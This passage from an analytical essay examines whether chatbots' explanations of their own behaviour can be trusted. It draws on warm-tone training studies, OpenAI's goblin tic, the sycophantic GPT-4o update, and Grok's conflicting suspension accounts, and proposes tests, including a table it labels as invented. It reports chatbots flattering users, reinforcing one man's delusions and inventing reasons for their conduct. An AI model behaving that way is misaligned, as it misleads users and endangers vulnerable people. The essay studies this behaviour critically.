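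Those warm versions came from a second dataset, which Shi and colleagues built from 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. With less distribution shift, warm training changed GSM8K scores by at most 4 points. But all three models became less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen3's from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. This dataset had no neutral version, so something else about the training could have caused the decline. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that warmth is not the root cause. In the body of the paper, Shi and colleagues are more cautious and blame both the mismatch and the choice of tone.

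The two studies agree on where comforting language comes from. The reply also measured empathy in answers to mental-health questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models trained on warm ShareGPT responses scored 4.28, 4.00 and 4.49, compared with 3.25, 3.04 and 3.19 for those trained on the original responses. Since the conversations and training settings were the same, the rewritten responses must have caused the difference of about one point. If one of these warm models attributed its manner to training on comforting responses, that explanation would be accurate.

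The studies show that training on warm replies can make a model comforting and that, in some models, it probably also reduces accuracy. They don't establish that warmth always has the same side effects, and Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, give further reason to doubt that it does. They also rewrote ShareGPT replies to be warm, and found that this made two of four models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and had the replies stay warm while calming the conversation down. Models trained on this version were still warmer than the originals, but all four became harder to trick. The side effect therefore depended on what accompanied the warmth in the training data.

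### Estimating the result without retraining

A developer who wants to know which training examples gave a chatbot a habit can't retrain the chatbot once for every example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of removing an example the gold standard, but describes computing it exactly as infeasible. Data attribution methods try to estimate that effect with less computation, mostly from a model that has already finished training.

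The best-known method is the influence function. Let f measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability of "we'll get through this together" in reply to a worried user. For a training example z,

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the example z. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) describe how f and that error respond to small changes in the weights. The Hessian H describes how the average error over the training examples curves as the weights change. If the influence is positive, giving z slightly more weight in training should make the phrase more probable. With N training examples, removing z should change f by about −influence(z)/N.

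The formula assumes a tiny change, so its estimate becomes less accurate as a researcher removes more training data. Suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 lowers the average by 0.9, but the true drop is 1.0, because the other nine numbers average 4. If the researcher removes five of the ten numbers, the predicted change is only half the true one.

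There are further errors with language models because H is far too large to compute exactly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes newer methods that approximate H, compress the gradients or follow the model through training. Others learn from models retrained on random subsets of the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

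Researchers can check a method that scores training examples by their influence on a model's output by retraining the model on many random subsets of its data. They add up the scores of the examples in each subset to predict the retrained model's output, then compare how the predictions and the real outputs are ranked. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this check assumes the effects of examples add up. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), researchers trained 100 copies of a language model with only 14 million parameters, each on half the data. Their method's best correlation was 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings.

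Adding up the effects of individual examples is especially doubtful for a common phrase. If a model learns to write "together" from thousands of replies, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing them all might have kept the model from learning the habit. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* identifies this redundancy as one reason attribution performs worse.

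Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence functions can find the training examples behind a behaviour, in this case abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They ranked the fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the 2.5% that should encourage abstention most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. One of the encouraging examples asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explains that she is fictional.

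The researchers then deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the same settings and data order. Neither change reliably had the predicted effect, and some effects went in the opposite direction. But when they kept the selected questions and replaced the replies with abstentions, the models abstained more often. Rewriting the replies to give answers made the models abstain less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

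The method had therefore found places where new replies could change the behaviour, which is useful to a developer who wants to change it. This is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a rewritten reply teaches the model something that wasn't in the original data and so doesn't show what the original reply had taught it. Deleting replies tests this more directly, and the deletions didn't confirm the ranking.

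The developer of the comforting chatbot could still use a ranking to decide which training examples to read first. If the top examples were mostly replies that opened with sympathy and then gave good advice, reassurance might be a side effect of training for advice. To test this, the developer could remove the sympathy from those replies, keep the advice and retrain the model. Training a second model with the same edit to randomly chosen sympathetic replies would show whether the top-ranked replies affected reassurance more than other sympathetic replies did.

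## Reports from deployed chatbots

In a retraining experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, but they decide in advance which behaviour to train. Reports from deployed chatbots describe behaviours that nobody planned, in products that hundreds of millions of people use. They can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory and matters to someone. They are much weaker evidence about its cause, because a company usually changes several things at once and nobody tests each change separately. Newspapers also prefer strange and harmful cases, so their coverage is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is.

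### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because one of its safety researchers had noticed them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

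OpenAI wasn't alarmed until GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a bigger increase. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with a system prompt that asked for a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

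That suggests the Nerdy prompt was a trigger, but users chose the personality, and someone who plays fantasy games might both pick Nerdy and bring up goblins. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, which gives a rough check. Total mentions would have stayed the same if users' interests were the only cause, but would have fallen by about 66% if the prompt was the cause and former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the ordinary rate. OpenAI reports that mentions did drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes the drop to the retirement.

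To find the origin, OpenAI examined answers the model had generated during reinforcement learning. For each task, it used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. The smallest number of datasets that fits this percentage is 21, with higher scores for creature answers in 16. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour creature answers only about 1% of the time. The pattern is therefore probably real, but the percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

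The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it.

It also describes a feedback loop that would make the habit grow. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often, developers use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes even more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

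### How well the account holds up

This is an unusually detailed explanation of a chatbot's habit, covering both what triggers it and where it came from. Its weakest part is the reward comparison, which used answers to the same task but did not control for how playful they were. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. Even if the reward depended on playfulness and not on creatures, those answers would still have scored higher on average.

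OpenAI leaves open whether the reward favoured creature metaphors themselves or a playful style that happened to include them. Near the beginning, it writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but when it describes the loop, it says the reward was for a playful style. A researcher could settle this with the fixed-answer comparison, by taking a Nerdy answer that calls a software bug "a stubborn little goblin", changing the goblin to a diva, and scoring both versions. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

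The newsletter Learn AI Repeat reports that mentions of "goblin" rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. It doesn't explain where these figures come from. If they are right, mentions rose most when the chatbot was supposed to be playful, which suggests that they accompanied playfulness.

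The same figures fit badly with OpenAI's finding that growth was nearly equal with and without the Nerdy prompt, since a rise of 3,881% is a factor of about 40 and a rise of 64% is a factor of 1.6. Both could still be true, because OpenAI measured samples during training, while the newsletter's figures seem to describe finished products, in which each personality has its own prompt.

The goblins were a side effect in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend them. If the reward responded only to playfulness, they were also a side effect of training, like the green balls in Sober's toy. If it gave points for the creatures themselves, training with the Nerdy prompt rewarded goblins directly, regardless of what the reward's designers wanted. The Nerdy reward never scored answers written without that prompt, so goblins in those answers were a side effect of the model learning to write with it. In fine-tuning,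 the model would have picked up goblins from the sample answers regardless of why they were there.

OpenAI's repairs don't help distinguish these possibilities. It removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words, so if goblins later became rarer, it would be unclear which change had worked. Filtering would probably make goblins rarer wherever they had come from. Four training runs, with both changes, each change alone and neither, would separate their effects. OpenAI reports no such runs, and no results from a model trained after the repairs. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so in Codex the company used an instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

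The reward also doesn't explain why goblins first appeared. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that they began appearing regularly in its author's chats in late March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before November. In late April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* still described a choice of default personalities as planned, so users couldn't have selected Nerdy in March.

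The blog suggests internet culture as another source. Tumblr users have long called themselves goblins and gremlins, Reddit users picked up the usage, and OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls that argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture can supply the vocabulary. That seems right to me. The model could have learned "little goblin" in pretraining, and the Nerdy reward could then have made it frequent.

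Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which also decides which of its investigations to publish. Outsiders can confirm that the habit existed. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post published just before OpenAI's account, quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena, who had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models on their site. No instruction suppressed those words there, and the operators saw the same habit.

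Finding the cause from outside OpenAI was harder. The post's author spent about an hour trying to get models to mention goblins, usually sampling ten replies per model and prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that the goblins did not come from training on human feedback, then added a link to OpenAI's account and conceded that the blogger Scott Alexander had been right.

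The tests covered lists of animals, but the habit showed up in metaphors. They were also small. If a habit appears in one reply out of 100, a sample of ten will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time.

Alexander had guessed that a couple of raters were very fond of goblins and that training had exaggerated their influence. OpenAI's account supports the part about exaggeration but doesn't mention raters. Mother Jones says human evaluators ranked the playful answers higher, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether people or another model produced the Nerdy scores. If a model did, references to goblins could have become more common without any person finding them funny.

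### Explanations of the goblins

Comparing this audit with the models' own explanations would be a good test, but the published accounts of the case don't seem to include such a comparison. There is no known record of a GPT model giving a reason when asked why it kept mentioning goblins. The closest is a comment under *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The commenter had asked GPT-5.5 about a goblin and mentioned liking it, and goblins and tiny hats then appeared in every other turn. The commenter didn't report what reason the model gave, if any. The exchange does illustrate a practical problem, since asking about a habit in a friendly way can encourage it.

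In March 2026, a commenter on *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a Hacker News thread started by pants2, proposed that creature metaphors are useful because they pack a complicated idea into one word. This sounds sensible, since engineers do talk about gremlins in the machine, and a chatbot could easily have given the same explanation. But if usefulness were the main reason, the metaphors should have been common wherever the model explained messy systems, and OpenAI found them concentrated in one personality.

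In ShortCutsTV's *A Conversation with Claude* (2026), a sociology blogger asked Claude, another company's chatbot, why ChatGPT "thinks it might be" a goblin. Claude called this a known phenomenon and suggested that language models, like goblins, can seem eager to please, chaotic, tricksy and inclined to hoard knowledge. None of these reasons matches the audit. The blogger had also misdescribed the habit, since OpenAI was investigating the model's use of metaphors, not a belief that it was a goblin. Claude was explaining another model's behaviour rather than its own, but the exchange shows how readily a chatbot can give reasons for something that didn't happen as described.

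Hidden instructions can change such answers too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that GPT-5.5, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex system prompt, which forbids talk of goblins. A Codex user would have seen the answer but not the prompt. The prompt contains many other instructions, so the ban itself may not be responsible for the change.

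Researchers could still question the older models, but they would need to switch off web search. A correct answer from a model trained on text from after April 2026 would be weak evidence of privileged access, because news outlets have widely reported OpenAI's explanation.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Flattery is harder to measure than the use of a word, and OpenAI was less sure of its cause. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

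In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model overly supportive but disingenuous. A few days later, it gave a more detailed and more cautious explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it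 did so broadly.

Weakening one signal could be enough to make a model more flattering. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.4. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, a flattering answer loses 0.14 points overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it gains 0.04 points, although each signal still scores flattery the same way. Someone who audited only the thumbs data would find the same preference before and after, and would miss the reason the model's behaviour changed.

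The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, because it allows a comparison of two versions. It can't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, since OpenAI reversed all the changes together. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately before combining them, and they had looked beneficial. But it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so those results couldn't show which change encouraged it. Retraining with one change left out each time would be more informative, but OpenAI doesn't report doing that in either post.

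The case also separates two senses of purpose, what the company intended and what the reward favoured. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the company didn't intend it. But the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. If people pressed thumbs-up because flattery made them feel good, then making them feel good was a purpose of the sycophancy in the second sense. The posts don't establish why people pressed the button.

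### Grok's reasons for its suspension

In those two cases, a company investigated its own model. In August 2025, many users instead asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, why his social network X had briefly suspended its account. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), Gizmodo (2025), NDTV (2025) and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM recorded Grok's answers.

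| Grok's account of the suspension | Recorded by |
|---|---|
| It had written that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza | AFP, Gizmodo, NDTV, BOOM |
| It had made "inappropriate posts", which xAI had removed | Gizmodo |
| "Pro-Israel users" had flagged it for hate speech | BOOM |
| There had been technical bugs, or users had flagged incorrect answers | AFP |
| Official details were unclear | NDTV |
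| There had been no suspension | Gizmodo, BOOM |

Some of these answers could be true together, since a post about Gaza might also count as inappropriate. The last one was false. Gizmodo couldn't verify the screenshots it had seen of the Gaza answer, though other outlets quoted much the same words. X gave no official explanation, so nobody outside the company can check which answer, if any, was right. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had his own reasons to play the matter down, but his second claim was probably correct, because X's decision to suspend an account wouldn't normally change the weights of a model that had already finished training.

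Grok also gave an AFP reporter an explanation of its own behaviour, which was that it had started "speaking more freely" because an update in July had loosened its filters. This claim about origin may be accurate, but Grok's July outbursts had already been widely reported, so a person who followed the news could have offered the same explanation. AFP nonetheless described the chatbot as lashing out at Musk for "censoring me", as though it had inside knowledge.

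Users worded their questions to Grok differently and asked at different times, and chance affects every reply. The reports can show that Grok's explanations were unreliable, but not how much each of these factors contributed to the variation in its answers.

### A mother asks what went wrong

The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) describes a second case, with far more serious consequences. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it encouraged him instead. When he asked whether he was unwell, it replied, "No. Not by any clinical standard." He went into hospital twice in May with manic episodes.

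His mother, Dawn Gajdosik, read hundreds of pages of the conversations, then typed "please self-report what went wrong" without mentioning her son's condition. ChatGPT answered that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode" and had given "the illusion of sentient companionship". In its final reflection it wrote, "I matched your tone and intensity", and later, "That is on me."

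The newspaper listed this self-report among the sources for its account, along with interviews and a full review of the chats from 1 May onwards. Irwin later sued OpenAI. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports that the complaint describes the answer as an admission of six failures, including "missing mental health support cues" and "encouraging over-engagement". Lawyers for Hachette and Cengage soon used Gemini's answer about its training data in much the same way.

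The self-report is credible because much of it agrees with the conversations that the newspaper quotes. Irwin had typed that he hoped he wasn't crazy, and had passed on his mother's remark that he was acting crazy. Anyone reading that could have suspected a manic episode and noticed that ChatGPT had done nothing to interrupt it. The answer may therefore have been a fair summary of the transcript, with no private information about the model.

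It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT behaved as it did. The phrase "encouraging over-engagement" describes, at most, an effect on Irwin, so it doesn't confirm the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive. Determining whether OpenAI intended that effect, or whether training rewarded it, would require examining the company's documents, preference data and reward models. The withdrawn update can't be the whole explanation either, because the conversations at issue took place in May, after the rollback.

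In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organisation EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) discuss Grok and the self-report. They argue that a chatbot asked what went wrong produces text that sounds like error analysis, and that it can't reflect on its outputs. The first point fits this case well. The second is broader than the evidence supports, because Lindsey found that some answers depend partly on earlier activations, but nothing in Gajdosik's exchange indicates that the chatbot's answers to her did.

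### Questions that contain their answers

Gajdosik had every reason to ask her question, but in asking it she assumed that something had gone wrong. The AI expert David Caswell also made an assumption when he asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt. His assumption had some basis, because xAI had earlier blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's posts about South Africa, but Grok was still guessing when it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. The sociology blogger's assumption about ChatGPT and goblins was mistaken, and Claude accepted it. A chatbot's acceptance of an assumption is therefore poor evidence that the assumption is true. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either, since Grok denied a suspension that had happened.

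Sycophancy makes a chatbot's account of its own behaviour harder to trust. ChatGPT told Irwin he was well, which he wanted to hear, and listed its failures when his mother asked for them. A tendency to give the answer a question invites could account for both replies, even though only the second was accurate. Someone who distrusts the reassurance as flattery has the same reason to be careful with the list of failures.

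A researcher could test this by varying the conversation. One version would replace "what went wrong" with a neutral request to assess the chat, and another would ask what went well. The most useful control would put Gajdosik's exact question after a harmless conversation, such as one about the IT problems that Irwin used to bring to ChatGPT. If the model apologised for serious failures there too, its apology in the real case would be weak evidence of what it had done. If it reported no failures, its answer would at least depend on what had happened in the conversation. Giving the same transcripts to a different model would then show whether a model that had not taken part could write the same answer.

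## A worked test of the claim "I said it to reassure you"

The user waiting for a biopsy result asked the chatbot why it had written, "I completely understand, and we'll get through this together." It answered, "To reassure you and build rapport." A researcher can split that answer into four claims, any of which could be wrong while the others are right:

- The phrase appears more often when users are distressed (the trigger claim).
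- It reassures people and builds rapport with them (the effect claim).
- Training favoured it because it reassured raters (the purpose claim).
- The developer wanted the chatbot to write it (the intention claim).

At least four other explanations could account for the same words. The model may be imitating human text, in which people often comfort each other this way. Training may have rewarded long or polite replies, which happened to contain comfort. The company running the chatbot may have asked for warmth in the system prompt. Or the model may write the phrase by default, whatever state the user is in.

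Several of these can be true at once. Habit contradicts the trigger claim, but the habit could have come from any kind of training.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the purpose claim with the four rivals. "Falls", "rises" and "no change" refer to how often the phrase appears.

| Test | Training favoured reassurance | Imitation of human text | Side effect of rewarding length or politeness | System prompt | Habit regardless of the user's state |
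|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the user's message calm | Falls | Falls | Little change | Little change, if the instruction covers everyone | No change |
| Delete the system prompt | No change | No change | No change | Falls | No change |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after preference training | Rises | Already common before | Rises | Rare in both without the prompt | No prediction |
| Add the phrase to a fixed answer | Scores higher than a polite sentence of equal length | Scores no higher | A polite or equally long sentence scores as high | No prediction | No prediction |
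| Add different words that readers find equally comforting | Score rises as much | No prediction | Score rises only if they are also polite or long | No prediction | No prediction |
| Retrain without rewarding comfort | Falls | No change | No change until the reward for length or politeness also goes | No change | No prediction |
| Show readers the reply with and without the phrase | Readers feel more reassured with it | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

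The test with a calm message is the easiest to run, but it can't distinguish the purpose claim from imitation, because people on forums also save this kind of comfort for someone who is worried. The test on readers can't confirm the purpose claim, but it can count against it, because a phrase that reassures nobody probably didn't reassure the raters either.

### A prompt experiment with enough answers

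To test the trigger claim, a researcher could collect 293 messages from people who mention a medical test and say they are worried. The researcher would then write a calm version of each message, changing only the words about feelings. The chatbot would answer both versions once with the system prompt "be warm with every customer" and once with no system prompt, which makes four conditions and 1,172 answers.

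The number 293 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates. Suppose the researcher wants to tell a rate of 30% from a rate of 20%. The experiment should detect a real difference of that size four times out of five (80% power), and should report a difference that doesn't exist only one time in twenty (the 5% level). The number of answers needed per condition is

n = (1.96·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p1·(1 − p1) + p2·(1 − p2)))² / (p1 − p2)²

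where p1 is 0.3, p2 is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. This gives about 293. Telling 40% from 20% takes only about 81 answers per condition, while telling 25% from 20% takes about 1,094. With 30 answers per condition, which was enough for the large effects CHIVE looked for, a researcher would detect the difference between 30% and 20% only about one time in seven.

The formula also assumes that the answers within a condition are independent. If the researcher took ten answers to each message, and answers to the same message had a correlation of 0.1, each condition would need 1.9 times as many answers, or about 557.

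The researcher should decide beforehand what counts as the phrase. A sensible definition is any promise to face the problem with the user, and whoever applies it shouldn't see the user's message. Sympathy in general needs its own score, because a chatbot could drop the phrase and still become more comforting. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) has one measure, a scale from 1 to 4 for emotional validation. A reply must name a specific emotion to earn a 2 and treat the emotion as making sense to earn a 3. The biopsy reply does neither, so it would probably score 1.

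There is some evidence that chatbots adjust their replies little to how bad a user's situation is. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected 3,652 replies to people facing verbal harassment. The replies came from four language models, laypeople and mental health professionals. The harassment ranged from mild (for example, "You're an idiot") to severe ("You deserve to die"). GPT-4o rated the emotional validation in each reply from 1 to 7.

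| Who replied | Mild harassment | Severe harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 5.88 | 5.96 |
| Laypeople | 2.38 | 2.81 |
| Mental health professionals | 2.21 | 2.67 |

The models' scores rose by only 0.08 points, although they had little room to rise. The small rise fits a warning in *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) that models may validate people too early, too often or without enough evidence that they should. But even the mild cases involved an insult, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have answered someone calm. Some of the replies GPT-4o rated were also its own.

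### Whether such language reassures people

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough recent trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings.

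People who used a relationship-seeking model felt more understood and connected than people who used a relationship-avoiding one, by 10.3 points out of 100. This is good evidence of rapport, but the evidence of reassurance is weaker. The relationship-seeking group's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points better, and the benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, which could easily be chance. Participants liked moderate relationship-seeking more than the strongest setting.

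Kirk and colleagues changed many things about the model at once and compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so their results can't isolate the effect of one sentence. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*. They showed 80 students screens from an imaginary medical chatbot. Some replies included lines such as "your concern is understandable", while others gave the same medical information without them. The students trusted the chatbot more when its replies included these lines. However, none of the students was waiting for a real diagnosis, and trusting a chatbot is different from feeling calmer.

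In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found effects on rapport that were similar in kind but modest. They instructed Gemini 2.0 to be more or less warm, competent or empathetic in conversations with 115 people, most of them young. Raising warmth from the lowest to the highest level increased feelings of closeness by 0.76 points on a 7-point scale. Doing the same with affective empathy, meaning signs of sharing the user's feelings, increased closeness by 0.27 points and had no detectable effect on trust.

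Some results suggest the opposite. In the US sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), "user relationship claims" by a chatbot consistently lowered how much people liked and trusted it. "We'll get through this together" might well count as such a claim. In a small pilot reported in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants rated an exercise coach as more enjoyable and satisfying when it did not express empathy.

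Comparing whole replies also makes it hard to separate comfort from practical help. Bergner and colleagues showed replies to 431 people, who rated GPT-4o's as more validating than the professionals' (5.25 against 4.07 out of 7, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations). But the language models also suggested more ways of coping, an average of 5.6 per reply against 1.3 for humans, and useful suggestions can make a person feel supported.

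A direct test of the phrase would therefore give two groups the same advice about the biopsy, one with the phrase and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. Both groups could rate the statement "Reading this response makes me feel comforted", which comes from the study *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 393 readers per group. People waiting for test results would make better participants than students imagining that they are.

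Even a large effect on readers wouldn't show that training favoured the phrase because of that effect. In the four-week trial, the researchers had prepared the warm model before any participant talked to it, so the participants' feelings can't explain why it was warm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers' reliance on short-term preferences may explain why current chatbots are so sociable. That is plausible, since the relationship-seeking model appealed to participants most in the first session, but the trial didn't examine any chatbot's preference data.

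### What raters and developers wanted

The purpose claim needs evidence about raters' choices and about what the reward model learned from them. A developer could ask raters whether comfort influenced them, but their answers might be no more accurate than the stocking buyers'. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the rejected answer as though they had chosen it, and they failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant praised a substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. A developer can avoid relying on raters' reasons by adding the phrase to a fixed answer and counting how often raters choose the version with the phrase.

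The claim about intention is easier to support in a general form. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. But a company could want all of these things and still dislike a chatbot promising to go through a biopsy with someone. To test the specific claim, a researcher would need guidelines or internal messages that discuss this kind of promise, preferably written before the training.

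### Checks on the explanation itself

If the chatbot's explanation depends on what caused the phrase, it should change when the cause changes, and it shouldn't change just because the user words the question differently. The researcher can put several questions to fresh copies of the same conversation:

- Why did you write that?
- What led to that sentence being in your reply?
- You wrote that to reassure me, didn't you?
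- You wrote that because your instructions told you to be warm, didn't you?
- You wrote that to keep me subscribed, didn't you?

If the model agrees with all three leading questions, that suggests it is following the user's lead. Wu found that models give way far more often under pressure. When the user calmly told them they had preferred an answer they had rejected, nine of fifteen models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the user explicitly pushed back against a choice the model had made, the typical model gave way in 91.4% of trials.

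A model can catch a false statement about its choice by rereading the conversation. When the first reply gave only the choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false statements, up from 1.5%, though six models still caught almost all of them. The conversation doesn't record why a phrase was common in training, so a false suggestion about that may be harder to reject.

The researcher can also insert a comforting phrase into the model's reply and ask the model why it wrote that phrase. To give the model a fair chance to object, the researcher could adapt the instructions from *From Simulation to Enaction*, which told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply and asked it to look for abrupt changes in style. If the model still answers "to reassure you" as often as it does for its own phrases, it is probably basing the explanation on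 the meaning of the words.

Finally, another model should explain the same transcript. If it gives the same reason equally often, the original explanation is no evidence of privileged access.

### An invented set of mixed results

Every result in this table is invented. In the example conversation about the biopsy, the company running the chatbot used the system prompt "be warm with every customer".

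| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Phrase with the system prompt | 52% of answers to worried users, 43% to calm users |
| Phrase without the system prompt | 30% of answers to worried users, 20% to calm users |
| Phrase at successive checkpoints (worried users, no system prompt) | 4% after pretraining, 12% after fine-tuning, 30% after reinforcement learning |
| Raters compare fixed answers with one added sentence | The phrase beats a neutral sentence in 51% of 2,000 comparisons, and a polite sentence beats it in 56% of another 2,000 |
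| Reward model's score, compared with a neutral sentence | +0.30 for the phrase, +0.28 for a polite sentence, +0.04 for an equally comforting sentence that isn't especially polite |
| Retraining with a reward that ignores politeness | Phrase in 14% of answers to worried users |
| Comfort felt by 800 readers, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 with the phrase, 4.6 with a neutral sentence (standard deviation 1.4) |
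| Connection felt by the same readers | 3.6 in both groups |
| Developer's guidelines from before training | Reassure worried users briefly, and avoid "we" |
| "To reassure you" given as the reason | 94% with the system prompt, 93% without it, 92% for an inserted phrase, 95% when another model explains |

The trigger claim is true but leaves out the larger influence. Without the system prompt, worry raises the rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. The instruction to be warm, which the chatbot's answer doesn't mention, raises it by about 22 points. Habit also explains part of the behaviour, since calm users get the phrase in 20% of answers even without the instruction.

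The claim about the phrase's effect is half right. The phrase comforts readers slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but there is no sign that it builds rapport.

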